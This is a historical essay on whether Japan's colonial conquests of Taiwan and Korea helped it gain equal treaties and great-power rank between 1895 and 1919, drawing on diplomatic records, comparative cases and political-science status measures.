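In June 1900 the Boxers, a Chinese movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing, and the Qing court sided with them. Eight powers sent troops, though many of Britain's soldiers were in South Africa. Japan, the only non-Western state among the eight, was now helping the Western powers to police China. It supplied the largest contingent of the force that marched on Beijing in August, by the usual counts between 8,000 and 10,000 of about 20,000 men.

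This cooperation mattered to the British government. In his covering despatch, printed in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Despatch Relative to the Anglo-Japanese Treaty* (1902), Lansdowne presented the alliance as the result of the previous two years' events in East Asia and the part Britain and Japan had played in dealing with them. He wrote that the two governments had stayed in close touch throughout the crisis and had found that their policies were identical. He was writing for publication, so he had reason to make the alliance sound natural, but the diplomacy after the siege supports his account. In June 1901 Komura, then Japan's envoy in Beijing, proposed a way out of a dispute over the indemnity China was to pay, and Britain accepted it. Within a week the British Cabinet had a paper suggesting an agreement with Japan.

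The expedition also seems to have influenced Article I. Lansdowne explained that he and Hayashi had added words to make clear that either power could act if disturbances endangered its subjects, and not only if another power attacked. Britain and Japan had both just acted for that reason in Beijing.

The expedition fits Shogo Suzuki's theory much better than Taiwan does, since Japan joined members of international society in coercing an outsider. But it did not make Japan the obvious ally. On 10 August 1900, while the allied column was still marching, Balfour wrote that if anyone could stop Russia in Manchuria it would be China, "and perhaps Japan". He and his colleagues then spent more than a year trying to come to terms with Germany. They had seen that Japanese troops were effective and that Japan agreed with Britain about China, which are both ordinary reasons to want a country as an ally.

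### Did anyone mention Taiwan?

In the arguments that Sugawara and Chapman quote, Bertie, Selborne, Kerr, Balfour, Salisbury and Lansdowne never give Japan credit for how it governed Taiwan. We would expect someone in the British discussions to have done so if ruling a colony well had won Japan the alliance. Hayashi does not mention using Taiwan as a selling point, although his prime minister, Katsura Tarō, had been the island's governor-general (Lone 1989).

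Ministers made much the same case in public. Lansdowne told the Lords that an alliance should be judged by whether the ally was desirable, whether the aims were commendable and whether Britain was giving too much in return. He said he would not take up the House's time on the first question, and just quoted Spencer's earlier praise of Japan's commercial and political influence, army and navy. According to a press report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, Cranborne told the Commons that the treaty arose solely from commercial motives and a wish to preserve the status quo. He pointed to Britain's navy and the nearness of Japan's military base as the means of enforcing it.

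Not all British ministers took Japan's fitness for granted by 1902. Balfour wrote that fighting for Germany and its partners would serve Britain's interests and "those of civilisation, to an extent which cannot be alleged with regard to Japan". Japan had ruled Taiwan for more than six years by then, so anyone who thought its colonial record proved him wrong could have said so. In the reply that Sugawara quotes, Lansdowne did not mention civilization and argued instead about the risk of war.

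Hayashi himself came closest to using the language of civilization. When Lansdowne asked in July 1901 why Japan had rejected a Russian proposal to make Korea a neutral buffer, Hayashi answered that Koreans were "totally incapable of governing themselves". Lansdowne remarked that Japan's position towards Korea was much like Britain's towards the Transvaal, one of the Boer republics that Britain was then fighting to annex. He evidently found it easy to see Japan as another empire with a troublesome neighbour. He could therefore understand Japan's demand, but nothing in the exchange suggests that it raised his opinion of Japan.

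Japan's navy and the Russian threat explain Britain's decision well enough without any appeal to colonial prestige. Conquest contributed indirectly, because Japan had spent much of the indemnity from its 1894–95 war with China on its armed forces. But that money came from winning the war rather than from governing Taiwan.

### Korea as part of the price

Domination could still have helped Japan if the alliance was a bargain between empires, as the exchange argument would suggest. Article I of the treaty lists British interests in China alongside Japanese interests in Korea and gives each ally the same right to defend its own. Bertie had linked Korea with the Yangtze from the start.

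Lansdowne also complained to Hayashi that Japan would gain more from the treaty, because its interests in Korea were much greater than Britain's along the Yangtze. Some British ministers wanted Japan to help defend India to make up the difference. Hayashi replied that Britain had more trade and territory at stake, and that Japanese help would be invaluable if a rebellion worse than the Boxers' broke out along the Yangtze. Neither man treated the wishes of Koreans or Chinese as relevant to the terms.

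Britain wanted the use of Japan's fleet and an assurance that Japan would not side with Russia. In return it offered protection against a coalition and a qualified acceptance of Japan's claims in Korea. This was not quite a trade of one possession for another, since the treaty does not mention Taiwan or India, and Britain did not need Japan's permission to rule India. These terms are closer to the security explanation of Japan's rise.

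Japan's ambitions in Korea helped it in two ways. They set it against Russia, which made it useful to Britain, and they gave both Russia and Britain something to offer it. But they also nearly ended the negotiations with Britain, because British ministers did not want to look like accomplices or be dragged into a war. Selborne's argument for an alliance depended on Japan's fleet, so it would have applied equally to a Japan that was just as strong but had no ambitions in Korea. However, such a Japan would have had less reason to fear a war with Russia, and so less need for a treaty that kept France out of one.

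## Korea: recognition traded for recognition

Between July 1905 and November 1908 Japan reached six understandings with the United States, Britain, Russia and France. In most of them, the other government accepted Japan's hold on Korea, openly or by implication, and Japan agreed to respect something its counterpart held elsewhere. The exchange argument seems much stronger here than for the alliance of 1902, which it fits only loosely. It still leaves open whether Korea was what Japan offered for its new rank or what it received because of that rank.

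### From the 1876 treaty to the war with Russia

In September 1875 a Japanese gunboat approached the forts on Kanghwa Island, which guarded the river route to Seoul, and drew their fire. Japan used the incident to press Korea for a treaty, sending envoys with warships much as the United States had sent Perry to Japan. In February 1876 Korea signed a treaty that opened Pusan and two other ports and let Japanese consuls try Japanese residents. From 1880 Japan also kept its own police in the ports.

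In the first article, the two governments described Korea as an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. This was less generous than it sounds, because Korea still sent tribute to China, and if it were independent in the European sense, it could no longer appeal to China as its overlord.

For years the clause did Japan little good. Chinese troops put down the coup by Fukuzawa's Korean friends in 1884, and China remained the stronger influence in Seoul until Japan seized the palace there in July 1894. In the peace treaty of 1895 China recognized Korea's full independence. Japan then lost most of what it had won. In October 1895 a band of Japanese organized by Japan's minister in Seoul murdered Queen Min, who had looked to Russia for support. Four months later King Kojong escaped to the Russian legation and ruled from there for a year. A memorandum of May 1896 let both Russia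 and Japan meddle in Korean affairs and allowed Japan to keep up to 200 military police to guard its telegraph line.

By then Japan had beaten China, acquired Taiwan and obtained Britain's promise to close its consular courts, but it still could not control Korea while Russia objected.

Japan and Russia later discussed a trade in which Russia would leave Korea to Japan and Japan would leave Manchuria to Russia. They could not agree on terms, and Japan attacked Russia in February 1904. Korea had declared itself neutral, but Japanese troops landed there. On 23 February the Korean government signed a protocol in which Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and gained the right to occupy strategic points. By August Korea had to accept Japanese-appointed advisers on finance and foreign affairs.

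That summer the Japanese army imposed martial law along the railways and telegraph lines, and later extended it to the whole country. By October 1905 its military police had sentenced at least 257 Koreans and executed 35 of them. When the Korean government asked to send officials to the trials, the Japanese replied that it had no right to demand this.

Japan took Port Arthur in January 1905, won the land battle of Mukden in March and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May. But it was running short of men and money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Japan was worried about how long it could keep fighting and asked President Roosevelt to mediate. Japan therefore had good reason to get other governments to accept its position in Korea while its victories were recent.

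### What each side conceded

| Date | Agreement | What Japan obtained | What the other side obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 1905 | Conversation between William Taft, the US secretary of war, and Prime Minister Katsura | Taft's opinion that Japanese control of Korea's foreign relations was a logical result of the war | Katsura's assurance that Japan had no designs on the Philippines |
| 12 August 1905 | Renewed alliance with Britain | Recognition of its right to control Korea; British help against an attack by even one power | Recognition of its right to act near India's frontier; Japanese help in defending India |
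| 5 September 1905 | Treaty of Portsmouth with Russia | Russian acceptance of its paramount position in Korea; the Liaodong lease, a railway in southern Manchuria and southern Sakhalin | Peace without paying an indemnity |
| 10 June 1907 | Agreement with France | Acceptance of its special interests in parts of China; a loan in Paris | Acceptance of French Indochina and of special interests in southern China |
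| 30 July 1907 | Secret convention with Russia | A free hand for the "further development" of its relations with Korea; a sphere in southern Manchuria | A sphere in northern Manchuria; recognition of special interests in Outer Mongolia |
| 30 November 1908 | Root–Takahira notes with the United States | American respect for its possessions in the Pacific region | Japanese respect for American possessions there, including Hawaii and the Philippines |

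The renewed alliance comes closest to a plain swap of one possession for another. In 1902 the allies had affirmed Korea's independence. The 1905 text, which "The World and Japan" Database reproduces, omits that promise, and its preamble mentions only the independence of China. Article 3 recognizes Japan's right to take whatever measures of "guidance, control, and protection" in Korea it thinks necessary, on the sole condition that it leave the trade of all nations on an equal footing. Article 4 recognizes Britain's right to take measures near the Indian frontier.

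Recognition over India was a small part of what Britain wanted. Sugawara found that Balfour, the prime minister, was at first unwilling to renew the alliance but later led the effort to extend it to India. The war in Manchuria had made him more anxious about a Russian invasion of India, and he hoped to use Japanese troops to resist it. The extended alliance gave him the obligation he had complained was missing in 1901. Article 3 was part of what Britain gave in return, and Japan could ask for it because its army had just shown that it could beat Russia's.

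France also wanted security. It was shifting its attention to Germany and feared for Indochina, which it could not easily defend against Japan. Japan wanted to borrow in Paris, and France made the loan depend on a guarantee for Indochina and on an agreement between Japan and Russia. France and Japan claimed a special interest in order in the parts of China next to territories where they had rights of sovereignty, occupation or "protection". For Japan, "protection" could only mean Korea. Japanese police afterwards cracked down on Vietnamese exiles who had been campaigning from Japan against French rule. Takekoshi had promoted this kind of understanding the year before.

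Russia bargained harder than the other powers. As Han explains in *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy*, Japanese leaders wanted Russia to accept the "future development" of Japan's relations with Korea, meaning annexation. The Russians understood this and asked for recognition of their position in Mongolia in return. Neither side seems to have asked whether Japan governed Korea well. The talks stalled over the terms, which is good evidence that both sides regarded them as an exchange.

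The Root–Takahira notes did not name Korea and added little about it. By 1908 the United States was more worried about Japanese emigration to California and Japan's growing hold on Manchuria.

### Did Taft and Katsura make a bargain?

The American entry in the table is the most disputed. Taft, passing through Tokyo with a party of congressmen, told Katsura that some pro-Russian Americans expected Japan to attack the Philippines next. Katsura denied any such intention and said that Korea, if left to itself, would again make reckless agreements with other powers and drag Japan into another war. Taft answered that, in his personal opinion, Korea should need Japan's consent to make treaties, and that this would help keep the peace. He thought Roosevelt would agree.

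The public did not learn of the conversation until 1924, when the historian Tyler Dennett published the memorandum and called it Roosevelt's "secret pact" with Japan. Many Koreans still see it that way. Halpin (2013), in *Teddy Roosevelt and the Taft-Katsura Agreement*, recalls that Americans rarely recognized the agreement's name, while Korean students and professors almost always talked at length about a betrayal. The historian Kees van Dijk also describes a signed secret memorandum in which each government recognized the other's control of a territory. He points out that the United States and Korea had promised in their 1882 treaty to use their good offices if another power treated either unjustly.

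Raymond Esthus challenged Dennett in 1959, arguing that the "agreement" in the document was only agreement that the notes were accurate. Most diplomatic historians now follow him. The archive's description of Taft's *Memorandum from William H. Taft to Elihu Root* (1905) lists a corrected draft of an account of a conversation, which supports his reading. Seeley and Larsen observe in *Imagining a Controversy* that scholars keep pointing out that Taft gave only a personal opinion, but that this has had little effect on how Koreans remember the episode.

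Roosevelt telegraphed Taft a few days later that he confirmed every word, which weakens the "personal opinion" point. From then on Katsura knew that the American president would not oppose a protectorate. Taft also treated the paper as sensitive. According to ICAS's *The Taft-Katsura Agreed Memorandum* (1905), which reproduces the documents, Taft withheld them in his covering note even from the American minister in Tokyo, unless Elihu Root, the secretary of state, chose to show him.

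The conversation gave Japan real help, but it is weak evidence for the exchange argument. Neither man made his statement conditional on the other's, and neither gave up anything he had planned to use. Japan was in no position to invade the Philippines in 1905, and Japanese troops were already all over Korea. Roosevelt had written in January that the United States could not possibly interfere for the Koreans against Japan, since they could not strike a blow in their own defence. That autumn, when a Japanese newspaper implied there had been a bargain, he privately rejected the idea that his country needed to reward anyone for leaving its territory alone.

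### The protectorate and the language of law

Japan still wanted Korea's signature. At Portsmouth its delegates had stated for the record that Japan would take measures impairing Korea's sovereignty only with the Korean government's agreement. In November 1905 Itō Hirobumi came to Seoul and pressed the Korean ministers one by one, with Japanese soldiers around the palace. On 17 November enough of them gave way. Under the treaty, Japan took over Korea's foreign relations and installed a resident-general in Seoul, a post Itō soon filled. An EBSCO reference article on the treaty describes the protests, petitions to the throne and suicides of Prince Min Yŏnghwan and other senior officials that followed. Kojong, who had taken the title of emperor in 1897, announced in an English-language newspaper in Seoul that he had never consented.

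*Japan's Colonization of Korea* (Dudden, 2006) helps explain why Japan went to such trouble over a signature that everyone knew was forced. It argues that Japanese officials made their empire legitimate by describing it fluently in the terms of international law. Words such as "independent", "sovereign" and "protectorate" had settled meanings among the powers, and only governments that used them to describe themselves could take part in international law. Japan's power came from elsewhere, on this account, but the vocabulary turned Japan's use of that power into ordinary legal practice, which other governments would recognize from their own colonies.

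In 1876 Japan used the word "independence" to separate Korea from China, and in 1904 it guaranteed that independence again while occupying the country. It then used "protectorate", the word France had used in Tunisia, to remove Korea from diplomacy altogether. Koreans could use the same language. Dudden writes that international terms strengthen the already strong but also inspire resistance.

Kojong tried to use them at the second Hague Peace Conference in 1907. He had some grounds for hope, because Russia, still bitter at its defeat, had promised in October 1905 to invite Korea and had included it in an April 1906 list of 47 invitees. But a new foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, wanted good relations with Japan so that Russia could concentrate on Europe. After replacing its legation in Seoul with a consulate-general, Russia had addressed the consul's credentials to the emperor of Korea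 because it still regarded Korea as a sovereign state. Under Izvolsky it readdressed them to the emperor of Japan.

Han uses Japanese diplomatic records to trace what followed. Russia told Japan in October 1906 that it would not invite Korea, but two weeks later a Japanese diplomat in Rome found Korea still on a Russian list. Itō concluded that Russia was keeping the question open as a bargaining chip. He urged his government to finish the agreement with France before the conference began, which would leave Korea without support from any of the main delegations. Japan and France signed five days before the conference opened.

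Three Korean envoys, Yi Sangsŏl, Yi Chun and Yi Wijong, reached The Hague about ten days after the 1907 peace conference opened. On 27 June they sent an appeal to every delegation except those of Japan and Britain, arguing that the 1905 treaty was invalid because Japan had imposed it by force. Izvolsky, the Russian foreign minister, had already instructed the conference's Russian chairman not to deal with them. The other powers also refused to admit them, because under the treaty Japan now controlled Korea's foreign relations.

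This was circular, because only a state that conducted its own foreign relations could bring a complaint to the conference, and the envoys' complaint was that Japan had illegally taken that right from Korea. The delegates avoided deciding whether the treaty was valid by treating it as if it were. Dudden's argument explains well why they found this easy, since many of them represented governments with protectorates of their own, but it explains less well why the answer was in doubt until a few months before. Russia changed its view of Korea's legal status when its interests in Europe changed, and it could defend either position in respectable legal terms.

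The envoys raised the Korean flag over their hotel and campaigned in the press. The British journalist William Stead printed their case, but he told a public meeting on 9 July that Korea was past saving, like a mouse already under the cat's chin. Yi Chun died in The Hague that month.

Japan's delegates had watched the envoys closely and worked to keep them out of the conference, but they did not try to stop them from speaking elsewhere. Han thinks Japan wanted to confirm in public that Korea was no longer a state by excluding the envoys, and to present itself as a liberal guardian like the Western colonial powers by tolerating their campaign. Komura, by then ambassador in London, compared Japan's task in Korea to Britain's in Egypt. The first motive is well documented, since it was the delegation's first instruction. Han infers the second mostly from the delegates' restraint, but they might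 also have held back to avoid drawing attention to the Koreans.

Any impression of tolerance Japan gave was brief. Itō saw the mission as a chance to take control of Korea's taxes, courts and army. Before Japan acted, the British, French and American ambassadors in Tokyo all told its government that whatever it chose to do was unavoidable. Itō forced Kojong to abdicate on 19 July. Five days later a new treaty gave Japan control of Korea's internal administration.

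### Did Korea raise Japan's standing, or follow from it?

Diplomatic rank is a rough measure of a country's standing. In 1905 great powers exchanged ambassadors with one another and sent lower-ranking ministers to most other countries. Hayashi signed the renewed alliance with Britain in August as a minister. In December he became Japan's first ambassador in London, when the two countries raised their legations to embassies. The United States, France and Germany made the same change in 1906, and Russia in 1908.

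The powers were closing their legations in Seoul at nearly the same time. The Americans left first, on 28 November 1905, eleven days after the protectorate treaty. Kojong had sent an American teacher, Homer Hulbert, to Washington with an appeal, but Hulbert could not get a proper hearing until the American government had made its decision. The British and the others closed theirs over the following months.

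Japan's victories over Russia came before both Korea's fall and Japan's rise to the first rank, and they explain both. Governments wanted a senior representative in the capital of a country that had beaten Russia, and for the same reason they would not quarrel with it over Korea. The dates therefore don't show that Korea's fall raised Japan's rank. Ruling a colony did not bring embassies by itself, since the Netherlands had far more colonial subjects than Japan and still exchanged only ministers rather than ambassadors.

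Japan had tried and failed to control Korea in 1896, with much the same aims and a Japanese-sponsored reform programme already under way. It succeeded ten years later because it had a British alliance and had defeated Russia, the one power willing to stop it. In August 1900, as Japanese troops helped to relieve the legations in Beijing, Roosevelt had written to a German friend that he would like to see Japan have Korea as a check on Russia, and that "she deserves it for what she has done".

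Japanese leaders treated Korea as a place where they could lose Western approval. When Itō became resident-general in 1906, he warned the Japanese garrison that foreign governments were watching it closely. To protect the reputation Japan already had, he cut the number of military police stations from 56 to 32 and removed the death penalty from the martial law rules.

Katsura also made the civilizing argument to Americans. In the week of his talk with Taft, he told the *New York Times* that Japan would bring Korea and China "the same benefits of modern development" that others had once forced on Japan. This resembles Shogo Suzuki's picture of a country that had learned both sets of rules. But Katsura was explaining what Japan would do with its victory, and his American listeners had already decided to allow it.

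Korea did help Japan to rise in less direct ways. Japan fought Russia largely over Korea, so without that ambition it might never have won the victory that impressed other powers. Japanese armies also used Korean territory and railways to reach Manchuria. And Japan's claims in Korea let it sign agreements with Britain in 1905 and France in 1907 in which the two sides held matching positions, a form of equal treatment that a state with no such claims could not have had. But Korea was mainly what Japan gained from these agreements. In return, Japan offered military help or a promise to leave its partner's colonies alone, and both were valuable because of its army and navy.

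### The war against the Righteous Armies

On 1 August 1907 Japan disbanded the Korean army. Soldiers in Seoul fought back, and 68 Koreans and four Japanese died, according to the University of Central Arkansas. Many of the survivors joined the Righteous Armies, volunteer bands already fighting the Japanese in the countryside, and made them far more dangerous. Some 10,000 men gathered to retake the capital and came within about 12 kilometres of it before Japanese troops drove them back.

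The rising had hardly begun when *Stamped Out* (1907), a report from Seoul in the Wellington newspaper Dominion, declared it over in early October, with 800 insurgents and 15 Japanese dead. Japanese records list 1,451 clashes in 1908, 898 in 1909 and 147 in 1910.

A year after Dominion declared the revolt finished, its article *Korean Insurgents* (1908) reported Japan's own count. Japanese soldiers and military police had killed 12,916 insurgents between July 1907 and August 1908, and 169 Japanese had died, a ratio of about 76 to 1. The insurgents had poor weapons, but this ratio also suggests that the army was killing villagers and prisoners and counting them as rebels. The journalist Frederick McKenzie, who travelled through the fighting and met some of the insurgent bands, described burnt towns in *The Tragedy of Korea*. Later totals put the insurgent dead at more than 17,000.

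Japan increasingly used Koreans to fight Koreans. Regular troops were too slow to catch small bands in the hills, so the military police spread out in hundreds of small posts and recruited Korean auxiliaries, including some soldiers from the army Japan had just dissolved. By the end of 1908, 4,234 of the military police's 6,632 men were Korean. Their commander, Akashi Motojirō, thought local recruits were cheap and knew the country, but he wanted enough Japanese to watch them.

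The revolt ended Itō's hope of governing through a cooperative Korean administration. He had favoured annexing Korea by stages. In the spring of 1909 he accepted a plan to annex it when the time was right, and in June he resigned. An Chunggŭn, a Korean nationalist who had fought with the Righteous Armies, shot him dead in Harbin that October.

### The Iljinhoe

Other Koreans worked for union with Japan. The Iljinhoe (also spelled Ilchinhoe) began in 1904, during the war with Russia, and became the largest political society in the country. One of its leaders, Song Pyŏngjun, had been an interpreter for the Japanese army. Another, Yi Yonggu, brought in provincial followers of the Tonghak, the religious movement behind the rebellion of 1894. The society endorsed a Japanese protectorate days before Itō imposed one, and it helped force Kojong to abdicate in 1907.

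Historians long treated the Ilchinhoe's members simply as traitors. Moon argues in *Populist Collaborators* that they were reformers willing to give up the monarchy's sovereignty if this secured rights and equality for ordinary people. In its early years the society encouraged people to refuse taxes owed to the royal household and tried to take local tax administration away from officials. Most members came from outside the aristocracy and resented its contempt.

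Suh (2016), in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe Studies*, accepts that the society stirred up popular politics but doubts that it represented most Koreans. Some members took up tenants' complaints and then took the supervisors' jobs for themselves. Withholding taxes from the palace also suited Japan, which wanted to weaken the emperor's finances. Moon's account better explains why a poor provincial might have joined. Suh is more convincing on what the leaders wanted by 1909, when they hoped Japanese power would help them get ahead of aristocrats like the prime minister, Yi Wanyong.

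On 4 December 1909 the Iljinhoe petitioned for Japan and Korea to unite. Sone Arasuke, Itō's successor as resident-general, was appalled, because he thought Japan should wait until Koreans wanted union and feared the petition would provoke more violence. Yi Wanyong rejected it four days later on Sone's instructions. But Terauchi Masatake, the Japanese army minister, had known about the petition in advance and wanted it kept alive. Katsura sided with Terauchi, and on 16 December the authorities accepted it. Many of the Iljinhoe's provincial members resigned, and Righteous Army fighters had long been attacking those who stayed.

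The Japanese cabinet had already approved annexation in July, so the petition did not cause it. But the petition strengthened the officials who wanted to act soon, and it let them present union as something Koreans had asked for. Terauchi replaced Sone in May 1910. By then Russia and Japan had drawn closer in opposing an American plan for the Manchurian railways, so Japan had less to fear from abroad.

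Japan kept up the legal forms to the end. In the treaty of 22 August 1910, the Korean emperor ceded all his rights of sovereignty to the emperor of Japan, who accepted them. Kurachi Tetsukichi, a Foreign Ministry official who had been at The Hague, later recalled choosing an unfamiliar Japanese word for "annexation" to make clear that Korea would cease to exist without sounding too violent. The Western powers lost their consular courts in Korea, but Japan promised to keep Korea's existing import duties for ten years to reassure their merchants. Japan regained full control of its own import duties in 1911.

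Japan dissolved the Iljinhoe in September 1910, about a month after annexation, along with Korea's other political societies. Japanese officials had never liked its activism over taxes and local government, and once they ruled Korea directly they had no use for an independent mass movement. Song accepted a Japanese title, while Yi Yonggu refused one and died in Japan in 1912. Japan also made a count of Yi Wanyong, the aristocrat whom both men had hoped to displace, who had signed the annexation treaty as prime minister.

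## Were colonies necessary or enough? Other states, and Japan after 1910

By July 1911 Japan had equal treaties, great-power rank and two large colonies. It had acquired them all within seventeen years, so it is hard to tell from Japan's history alone which depended on which. Other states had some of these without the others.

### Equal treaties and high rank without overseas colonies

Siam, now Thailand, had treaties much like Japan's. Its 1855 agreement with Britain set up consular courts and limited import duties to 3 per cent. Siam began to recover jurisdiction by giving up land. In 1907 it ceded what is now north-western Cambodia to France, and in 1909 it ceded four Malay states to Britain. In return, both countries let Siamese courts try many people whom their consuls had protected. Siam joined the Allies in 1917 and sent about 1,300 men to France. In 1920 the United States agreed,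 with some conditions, to give up its consular courts and the limits on Siamese duties, and by 1926 the main European governments had done the same. The last restrictions ended in the late 1930s. By then Siam belonged to the League of Nations, but nobody considered it a great power.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a non-Western state had to dominate others to end its unequal treaties. The evidence is imperfect because Bangkok still ruled Lao and Malay subjects and put down revolts among them around 1902. But Siam gave up rule over other people in exchange for authority at home, while Japan was extending its rule abroad. Siam also waited about 25 years longer than Japan to end the foreign courts. An empire might have shortened the wait, though Siam also finished its legal codes much later and had no navy that Britain needed.

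It is harder to test whether great-power rank required colonies. Austria-Hungary was a great power until it collapsed in 1918, with no overseas colony except a small concession in the Chinese port of Tianjin. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix comparing scholars' lists of major powers, observes that Austria-Hungary and Japan rarely had ambitions outside their home regions. But Austria-Hungary ruled Czechs, Poles, Croats and many others, and in 1878 it occupied Bosnia, where its officials spoke of a civilizing mission. Its case shows that a great power did not need overseas colonies, but not that it could do without ruling other peoples.

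Germany before 1884 is a somewhat clearer case of a great power without colonies. Barnhart (2014), in *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression*, dates Germany's official turn to colonies to that year. Germany had been a great power since its unification in 1871, and in 1878 it hosted the congress that revised Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire. It had Polish and French-speaking subjects who had not chosen to be German, but it owed its rank to its victories over Austria and France, and to the army and industry behind them.

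Japan was the only non-Western state to become a great power in this period, so we cannot tell from these years whether such a state could have done so without an empire.

### Empires that remained unequal

The Ottoman Empire ruled Arabs, Armenians, Kurds and, for most of the nineteenth century, millions of Christians in the Balkans. In 1856 the European powers formally admitted it to their system of public law but kept their consular courts and tariff privileges there. The Ottoman government declared these privileges void in 1914, but the Allies accepted their abolition only in the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923, and limits on Turkish tariffs lasted until 1929. By the time Turkey got this equal treaty, the empire had lost nearly all its non-Turkish provinces and a new Turkish government had beaten a Greek invasion.

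China is also evidence that colonies were not enough. The Qing ruled Tibet, Mongolia and Xinjiang, yet China was still subject to British consular courts thirty years after the dynasty fell.

Someone who believes in the demonstration argument could reply that whether domination earns recognition depends on whom a state dominates and how. European newspapers treated Ottoman massacres of Bulgarians and Armenians as proof of barbarism, partly because the victims were Christians. Japan ruled people whom most Europeans already ranked low. This reply preserves the argument but weakens it, because domination would then earn recognition only when the states granting recognition approved of it, so it could not be enough by itself.

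Portugal shows how little colonies might do for a state's rank. It had one of the oldest European empires, and by Barnhart's figures it added 909,000 square kilometres in Africa during the scramble that began in 1881. In January 1890 Britain demanded that Portuguese forces leave territory between Angola and Mozambique, and Portugal gave way the same day. In 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed on how to divide Portugal's colonies if it needed a loan it could not repay.

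Belgium's single acquisition, the Congo, covered more than 2.3 million square kilometres, over seventy times Belgium's own area. King Leopold II held it personally until 1908, when the Belgian state took it over after an international campaign against the atrocities there. The Congo made Belgium richer, but Belgium is not on any of the four lists of great powers in *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*.

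The number of delegates each state had at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 is a rough measure of its rank. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States had five each, Belgium had three, and Portugal and Siam had two each.

Belgium and Portugal already had equal treaties, because other European governments regarded them as civilized. Colonies were therefore neither necessary nor enough for treaty equality. Great powers commonly had them, but seem to have been strong for other reasons.

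### What statistics can and cannot settle

Political scientists have tried to study such questions across many countries. To do so, they need a list of great powers, which they often call major powers. The usual list comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on states and wars, and it counts Japan as a major power from 1895. Other scholars choose later dates.

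| List | Japan becomes a major power | Japan's position that year |
|---|---|---|
| J. David Singer and Melvin Small (Correlates of War) | 1895 | Takes Taiwan and gives up Liaodong; foreign consular courts still operate in Japan |
| George Modelski | 1900 | Joins the Beijing expedition; the consular courts have closed, but Japan has no ally |
| Jack Levy | 1905 | Defeats Russia and takes over Korea's foreign relations; a treaty still limits its import duties |

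If Japan became a major power in 1895, the first date, it did so before its treaties were equal and in the same year that three other powers made it surrender territory. By 1905, the last date, it had held Taiwan for ten years. A researcher could therefore find that Japan gained colonies before it became a major power or at the same time, depending on which list they chose.

The choice would matter less if the lists rested on a clear test for major powers. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a country before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France to count as a state. For major powers, the codebook describes a file of start and end dates but gives no rule for choosing them. According to the appendix *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, the standard list rests on agreement among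 coders, and judging a state's status involves some reasoning after the event. Coders may have chosen 1895 for Japan because it won a war and a colony that year. If so, finding that colonies and rank coincided would be circular.

Singer and Small, Modelski, and Levy all date the United States' start as a great power to between 1898 and 1900, just as it defeated Spain and took the Philippines. Like Japan, it won a war and gained colonies at the same time, so we cannot use either country's date to separate the effect of the victory from that of the colonies.

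The test for ordinary states has a different weakness, because it can leave out states that Europeans never recognized. Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* takes up the criticism that the test is Eurocentric, and adds countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. The original rule is reasonable for tracking European recognition, but its omissions make it a poor way to study how recognition harmed other people.

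Coding choices can make a comparison consistent and repeatable, and varying them can show whether the result depends on a particular definition. But they do not explain why Lansdowne or Roosevelt thought Japan worth consulting.

#### Humiliation and the scramble for Africa

Barnhart's 2014 study avoids some of these problems because it examines decisions, using government papers and historians' work. It covers France's moves into Tunisia in 1881 and the Congo in 1882, and Germany's claims to Togo, Cameroon and Angra Pequeña, in present-day Namibia, in 1884. Barnhart argues that states seek status most aggressively after an event that casts doubt on their status. Leaders who cannot safely take revenge on the state that humiliated them may take land from someone weaker, to signal that their state still expects to be treated as a great power.

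France had lost a war to Germany in 1870–71 and could not reverse the result. Bismarck had thought colonies were a waste of resources, but he changed course when Britain brushed aside his enquiries about Angra Pequeña. Barnhart finds that leaders in both countries expected high costs and little material gain. The Tunisian expedition is hard to explain as a bid for popularity, because French voters disliked it enough to help bring down the prime minister, Jules Ferry.

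Blankenship (2016), in *Article Review 62*, finds the evidence largely persuasive but asks why France waited ten years to respond to its defeat, and why Britain did not feel humiliated when Germany ignored British objections. British officials instead apologized to Germany for the slight. For the Japanese case, this apology suggests that seizing territory sometimes did win better treatment from a great power. But Germany was already a great power, and it won the apology by acting boldly, before it had governed anything in Africa.

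In a later statistical study of territorial changes from 1816 to 2000, Barnhart (2017) found that after a humiliating, involuntary loss of territory, great powers were more likely to attempt aggressive gains, particularly from states that had nothing to do with the loss.

Japan's forced return of Liaodong only partly fits the pattern of a humiliated state turning on a third party. Japan did go on to take Korea, which had not humiliated it. But it had already stormed the palace in Seoul nine months before it lost Liaodong, and in 1905 it took Liaodong back from Russia, one of the three powers that had forced the return. The humiliation may have hardened a policy that Japan already had.

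#### Does war raise a state's status?

Barnhart explains why a government might want territory. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, also tests whether fighting raises a state's status. He measures status using the network of diplomatic missions among states since the early nineteenth century. He assumes that a state ranks higher when others, especially high-ranking ones, send it diplomats. A status deficit is the gap between a state's rank and the rank its power would lead it to expect.

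States with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Comparisons within a state's peer group mattered most. Starting a conflict and winning one were each associated with substantial gains in status five and ten years later.

Renshon's result is the best statistical support for the idea that violence helped Japan rise. It fits Japan's victories well, since Japan started its wars with China and Russia, won both, and exchanged ambassadors with the leading powers soon after the second. But the result is about conflicts, and it offers little evidence about Japan's colonies, because governing Taiwan for thirty years differs a good deal from fighting a rival empire. A rising state may also be more willing to start wars because it expects to win, and other governments might have sent it more diplomats anyway.

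### Paris, 1919

Japan had fought on the Allied side in the First World War, seizing Germany's base in Shandong and its Pacific islands north of the equator. At the Paris Peace Conference it had as many delegates as Britain, and it would have a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations. But the leaders of Britain, France, Italy and the United States settled many of the main questions among themselves and brought in Japan when they discussed East Asia.

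On 13 February 1919 the Japanese delegate Makino Nobuaki proposed a clause for the League Covenant that would commit members to treating foreigners from every other member state equally, regardless of race or nationality. Japan especially wanted to protect its emigrants. California had restricted their right to own land in 1913, and Australia kept them out. After the proposal failed, Makino suggested weaker wording for the preamble that endorsed the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals but no longer mentioned race.

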